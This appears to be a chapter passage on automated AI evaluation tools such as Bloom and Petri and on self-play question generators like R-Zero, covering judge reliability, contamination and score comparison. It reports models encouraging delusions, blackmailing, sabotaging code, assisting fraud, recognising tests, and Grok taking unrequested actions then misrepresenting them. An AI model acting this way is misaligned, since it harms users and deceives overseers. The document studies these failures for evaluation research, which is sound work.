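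*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages, each carried out by a language model. One of its examples is delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs.

1. A model reads the description, along with any example conversations, and writes an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.
2. It invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour. Each one specifies the situation, the user, the tested model's instructions and any tools. The user might believe, for instance, that they can talk to their pet by telepathy.
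3. An agent plays the user and simulates the tools, adapting to what the tested model does.
4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or higher. Gupta and colleagues produced tests of four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour.

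Petri, the auditing tool that Anthropic's automated researchers faced as a final test, starts from instructions that people write, and its first release had 111 of them. Its auditor can rewind a conversation to try something else, or write the beginning of the tested model's reply, neither of which Bloom does. Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for discovering a problem and Bloom for measuring how common it is. The two now work together. In the setup described in *Petri Bloom*, documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over Petri in 2026, Bloom writes the instructions and the scoring guide, and Petri's auditor and judge do the rest.

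### Checks on Bloom's scores

Nobody knows how often a real model misbehaves, so Gupta and colleagues deliberately made flawed ones by instructing Claude models to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery or growing steadily more cheerful during a conversation. They hid these instructions from the judge. For nine of the ten behaviours, Bloom clearly separated the instructed models from the same models without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion. In the transcripts, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

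This was an easy test because the researchers used the same description to create each flaw and to generate the scenarios meant to reveal it. A flaw that arose by accident in training would come with no such description, so Bloom might generate scenarios that don't reveal it.

They also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of any judge they tried, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.86 correlation is roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The Claude judges had an advantage because the team had refined the judge's instructions using these two models' mistakes.

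Rankings were less stable when the researchers changed the settings. In a test of whether models favour their own work, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other Claude models changed considerably with how much the evaluating model reasoned. Researchers therefore need to report the settings along with any Bloom score, as Gupta and colleagues recommend.

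### AutoBencher's search for weak topics

Bloom looks for a behaviour that a researcher has already chosen. *AutoBencher* (2024) introduced a system that chooses the subject as well. A language model proposes topics, writes questions on them, tests other models and uses the results to propose more topics. It looks for topics that are important, difficult for existing models, and novel, meaning that they rank models differently from earlier tests.

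The question-writing system has information that the tested models lack, such as an encyclopedia article on the topic, so it can write questions that it could not have answered unaided. The resulting datasets averaged 22% harder and 27% more novel than existing ones by the researchers' measures. About 5% of the answers were wrong, and a run cost about $15. The tested models were from the GPT-4 era, so the weaknesses found in them are out of date, but the method does not depend on those models.

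As with Humanity's Last Exam, selecting difficult questions also favors questions with wrong answer keys. AutoBencher may choose a whole topic because more of the answer keys in it are wrong, even if the tested models are no weaker on it than on other topics.

### Question writers that earn rewards for difficulty

Reinforcement learning can also train the question writer. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write and solve short programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The model has to follow the program step by step to predict an output, but it can find an input by trying different values. To write a missing program, it has to generalise from several inputs and outputs, and the researchers check its program on examples it has not seen.

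The Python interpreter runs the program to obtain the answer, so the writer cannot supply a wrong one. The researchers reject programs that crash, and they run each program twice to catch those whose output varies. The writer's reward is 1 minus the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it is 0 if they all fail.

R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, describe, writes mathematics problems and has no interpreter to answer them. It starts with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes and a Solver that answers. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and the most common answer becomes the answer key. If *p* is the share of the ten that agree with the key, the Challenger's reward is

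1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

less a penalty if the problem resembles others in the same batch. The table compares the two rewards, leaving out that penalty. For Absolute Zero the share is of correct answers, and for R-Zero it is of answers that agree.

| Share of attempts | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
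| 100% | 0 | 0 |

After training, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems. The researchers keep those where three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree, then train the Solver on them, rewarding it for giving the majority answer. Both models then repeat the process, with the Challenger now writing for a better Solver. As with Dynabench, the questions follow the model's current weaknesses, but in R-Zero nobody checks the answers.

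### Scores and answer keys over successive rounds

Three rounds of R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, from 42.6% to 49.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks. With an untrained Challenger, the Solver reached only 45.0%, so rewarding the Challenger for difficult questions accounted for most of the gain. Training on human-written problems with known answers gave 50.6%, 0.7 points more than R-Zero.

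The scores then fell. The next table comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, with slightly different averages. It compares R-Zero with a version in which a single model both wrote and solved the problems. Google's Gemini judged whether the answer keys were right.

| Round | Score, two models | Correct keys, two models | Score, one model | Correct keys, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
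| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

As the problems got harder, the Solver's majority answer was wrong more often, and the Solver trained on those wrong answers. Chengsong Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that this is a fundamental problem for the approach. Wrong answer keys can't fully explain why models decline, because the smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when 70.6% of its keys were right, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that models also lose variety when they train only on their own output.

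Memorisation may partly explain how Qwen3 improved at mathematics even though half of its answer keys were wrong. Random rewards also raised Qwen2.5's scores on MATH, perhaps partly by bringing out memorised solutions, and Qwen3 may behave similarly. R-Zero added only about 2 to 3 points to the mathematics averages of two OctoThinker models, which are based on Meta's Llama. But Qwen3-4B also gained 5 points on MMLU-Pro, so memorised mathematics probably doesn't explain all of its gains.

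The same doubt applies to Absolute Zero, even though its answer keys were right. Training with Absolute Zero raised the average mathematics score of a Qwen2.5 coding model with 7 billion parameters by 15.2 points, and that of Llama 3.1 8B by 3.4. On the 2025 AIME, which Wu and colleagues found Qwen2.5 could not complete from memory, the Qwen coding model rose from 3.3% to 10%, or from one problem to three. The average across coding and mathematics rose more for larger Qwen coding models, by 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 with 14 billion.

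Zhao and colleagues also saw the Llama version occasionally produce worrying chains of thought. The training rewarded the model only for writing and solving puzzles, so the loop had no step for finding or correcting such problems.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems extend the method to other kinds of question, mostly by checking answers against something other than the solver's own output. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching, and relies on the search environment for evidence. As the solver improves, the writer gets less reward for simple questions, which pushes it towards questions that need more steps. For questions about images, *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder that turns the writer's idea into a program that draws the picture.

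Open-ended writing is harder because it has no single right answer, and Huang and colleagues named it as a limit of R-Zero. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the question writer and solver. *LongZero* (2026), which works on reasoning over long texts, lists further extensions to games and agents. If a model could train on social situations it wrote itself, with a judge for its conduct, its training generator would be much like Bloom.

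### Whether evaluation can stay ahead

When developers use test results to improve a model, the test stays informative only if its generator finds weaknesses faster than training removes them. Suppose a model has 200 weaknesses, and the generator can write scenarios that expose 120 of them. It finds 15 a month, and the developer can fix 10. For the first eight months, the test keeps showing failures and the list of unfixed problems grows. By then the generator has found all 120. Four months later the developer has fixed them, and the model gets a perfect score even though it still has 80 weaknesses.

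If the generator found only 5 failures a month, the developer could fix each one almost immediately. The model would look nearly perfect from the start because the search was slow.

A second generator may help. If it was built independently and could also produce scenarios for 60% of weaknesses, it would find about 48 of the remaining 80. A copy of the first would find none, however many scenarios it produced. The same problem arises if the developer used the first generator to write the training data, because training and testing would then miss the same weaknesses. Real weaknesses are harder to count, and fixing one may fix or create others, but the example shows why a falling failure rate is weak evidence when one generator supplies both the training data and the test questions.

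New scenarios still reveal new failures. A year after the blackmail tests, Lynch and colleagues reported that frontier models had sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. It is unclear whether a generator working only from the original blackmail description would have produced any of those scenarios.

### How training and evaluation become linked

Test questions and training data are most directly linked when the same model writes both. Claude wrote the scenarios that Anthropic used to train against blackmail, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote, acted out and judged the four tests that Gupta and colleagues released with Bloom. Their experiments show that the choice of model matters. When asked for political questions, Grok 4 wrote more that leaned towards the Democrats than other models did, while GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones. In another experiment, several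 models acted out the same scenarios with a Claude model that had been instructed to become more and more cheerful. The judge's scores for this model and an ordinary one differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios and about 6 points when the other models did, so a developer who relied on GPT-5 alone would have missed the flaw.

Using a different model breaks this link only partly, because two models given the same description may write similar scenarios. Many of the descriptions are public. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 built-in instructions, and Bloom comes with more than 20 behaviours. Anyone can use them to check a published result, but any developer can also use them to generate training data. Like a new seed in Reasoning Gym, a new Bloom run from the same description may only produce variations on the same basic situation. For its self-preservation test,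 the team gave Bloom a transcript from the original blackmail scenarios as an example.

Published transcripts are a third route. Bloom's public repository includes example conversations, and Gupta and colleagues warn that models may get better at recognising tests if Bloom's output enters their training data. Without memorising any scenario, a model could learn the style in which an AI evaluator writes emails or invents companies, and that style would also appear in unpublished scenarios. Searching the training data for copied text would not remove the style.

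Finally, developers train on what the tests reveal, as they should. But once a developer has used a failing scenario to change the model, the generator that wrote it is part of the training process. Its scores then measure broader improvement as poorly as the honeypots did after training on close copies. To measure broader improvement, the developer needs scenarios written by people or models that did not see the failures, based on descriptions that nobody used in training.

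Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that the tool would remain independent of any AI developer (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 8 May 2026). The transfer makes it harder for one company to shape the test in its own favour, but it doesn't stop a company from training on the public instructions. Meridian Labs or a government institute could do more to prevent that by keeping a private set of descriptions and replacing it after each major release.

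### Faults in the generated questions

An independent generator is of little use if its questions are bad. AutoBencher's 5% of wrong answers is tolerable for most purposes, but R-Zero's answer keys contain too many errors to make a useful test. Before turning to Gemini, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o check 200 problems from each of the first three rounds, and it judged 79%, 69% and then 63% of the keys correct. If GPT-4o was right, a perfect mathematician would score only 63% on the last set. Gemini judged only 48.8% of the keys from that round correct. The two models may have checked different problems, but the gap is large enough to suggest that at least one of them often misjudged the keys.

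R-Zero also rewards ambiguous questions. Consider the question "How many even numbers are there between 1 and 10?" The answer is 5 if the range includes 10 and 4 if it does not. A Solver that picks a reading at random will give each answer about half the time, and the Challenger will receive close to the maximum reward. For a clear problem that the Solver gets right nine times out of ten, the Challenger receives 0.2. Huang and colleagues point out that their filter removes many badly worded problems, because the Solver's answers to those tend to vary widely. When they switched the filter off, the average score on general reasoning fell from 31.2% to 26.7%. But a question with two plausible readings produces the same even split as a good hard problem, so the filter keeps it.

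Python prevents wrong answer keys in Absolute Zero, but it can't determine whether a puzzle is worth solving. Bouzenia and Pradel likewise caution that a task that runs may still be invalid. Bloom, by contrast, suits subjective behaviour, and Gupta and colleagues advise against using it where the judge would have to decide whether a complex proof is right or whether code works.

Generated scenarios can also be unrealistic. In a Petri experiment, Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to report their employer for dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have been reacting to the outline of a story about corporate wrongdoing. A high rate of whistleblowing in such a test is a poor predictor of what the models would do with evidence of a real crime.

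Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes meant to make test scenarios more believable. Researchers rewrote the instructions with specific names and background, and a second model checked every message from the auditor and sent back implausible ones. Together, the changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising a test by a median of 47.3%, compared with 21.7% for the rewriting alone and 37.2% for the checker alone. This measure counts only recognition that models put into words. Several models also took less unrequested initiative after the changes. The transcripts showed that some had missed the opportunity because the researchers had buried it among routine material, so an apparently safer score can mean that the test has become too subtle.

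Judges may favour models like themselves. Bloom's test of self-preference shows that models sometimes choose an option because it is labelled as theirs, and a Claude judge may recognise Claude's style without any label. Petri 2.0 had judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score every conversation. If each judge lowered the misconduct score of its own company's models by 0.06, averaging the three would reduce the advantage to 0.02, but models from other companies would still get none. Grok 4, which had no judge from its own developer, stood out for deceiving users. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Grok repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them, so biased judges are unlikely to be the main reason it stood out.

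### Comparing scores when the questions change

When a generator keeps writing harder questions, scores from different versions of a test are difficult to compare. If the same model scores 70% on the old version and 60% on the new one, the new version is 10 points harder for that model. A newer model that scores 65% on the new version would probably have scored about 75% on the old one.

Adding 10 points fails near the top of the scale, where a model that scored 92% would get 102%. The usual solution is to convert each score *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For the first model, the log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.41, a difference of 0.44. Adding 0.44 to the log-odds of the other scores and converting back turns 65% into about 74% and 92% into about 95%.

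The tester may be unable to rerun the old model because its developer has withdrawn it. In that case, the tester can keep some questions, called anchor questions, the same in every version. Suppose model A, since withdrawn, scored 70% on the anchors and 70% on the other questions in the old version. Model B takes the new version, which has the same anchors, but the other questions are new. The table shows two ways B could score 70% on the new questions.

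| Model | Anchors | Other questions in its version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% |
| B, if it is better than A | 80% | 70% |
| B, if it is as good as A and half the anchors leaked | 82.5% | 70% |

In the second row, B scores 10 points higher than A on identical questions, so the tester correctly concludes that B is better and that the new questions are harder. In the third row, B is no better than A and the new questions are no harder than the old, but half the anchors were in B's training data and it answers 95% of those correctly. The tester sees the same pattern, with an even larger difference, and wrongly draws the same conclusion.

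If the tester adds 12.5 points to every score on the new version to make it comparable with the old one, the error also inflates the scores of models that never saw the anchors. The ranking stays the same, but progress since the old version looks much greater than it was. If more leaked anchors link the next version to this one, the errors add up. Anchors are especially likely to leak because the tester uses them longer than other questions.

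R-Zero's results show how much a comparison of difficulty can depend on the model tested. Huang and colleagues tested the first-round Solver on problems from the first and third rounds. Its score fell from 59% to 47%, and they concluded that the problems had become harder. The untrained model's score fell only from 48% to 44%. The first-round Solver had trained on problems from the first-round Challenger, which may have made the earlier set look easier than it was. With 200 problems in each set, the 8-point difference between the two falls could also be due to chance.

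Keeping the anchors private delays leaks, and replacing a few in each version limits how long each one is exposed. A tester also needs enough anchors. With 100, the standard error of the difference between A and B could be as high as 6 points, so the 10-point lead in the second row would not be convincing.

A more reliable link is a model whose weights the tester keeps and whose training ended before the first version existed. It cannot learn the questions between versions, so any change in its score beyond sampling error must come from the questions. The generator should not have used this model to find difficult questions, because its score would then fall more than other models' scores, as RoBERTa's did in Adversarial NLI. Several old models of different kinds would be better than one.

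Tests of conduct need this kind of reference even more. Anthropic notes that Petri's scores are mainly meaningful relative to each other, since their absolute level depends on how many of the instructions give a model the chance to misbehave. When it expanded the set to 181 instructions, it ran every model in its new comparison on all of them. It also suggests trying new instructions on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehaves more readily. That model stays the same, so if it began to look safe on a new version of the test, the cause would be a change in the scenarios.
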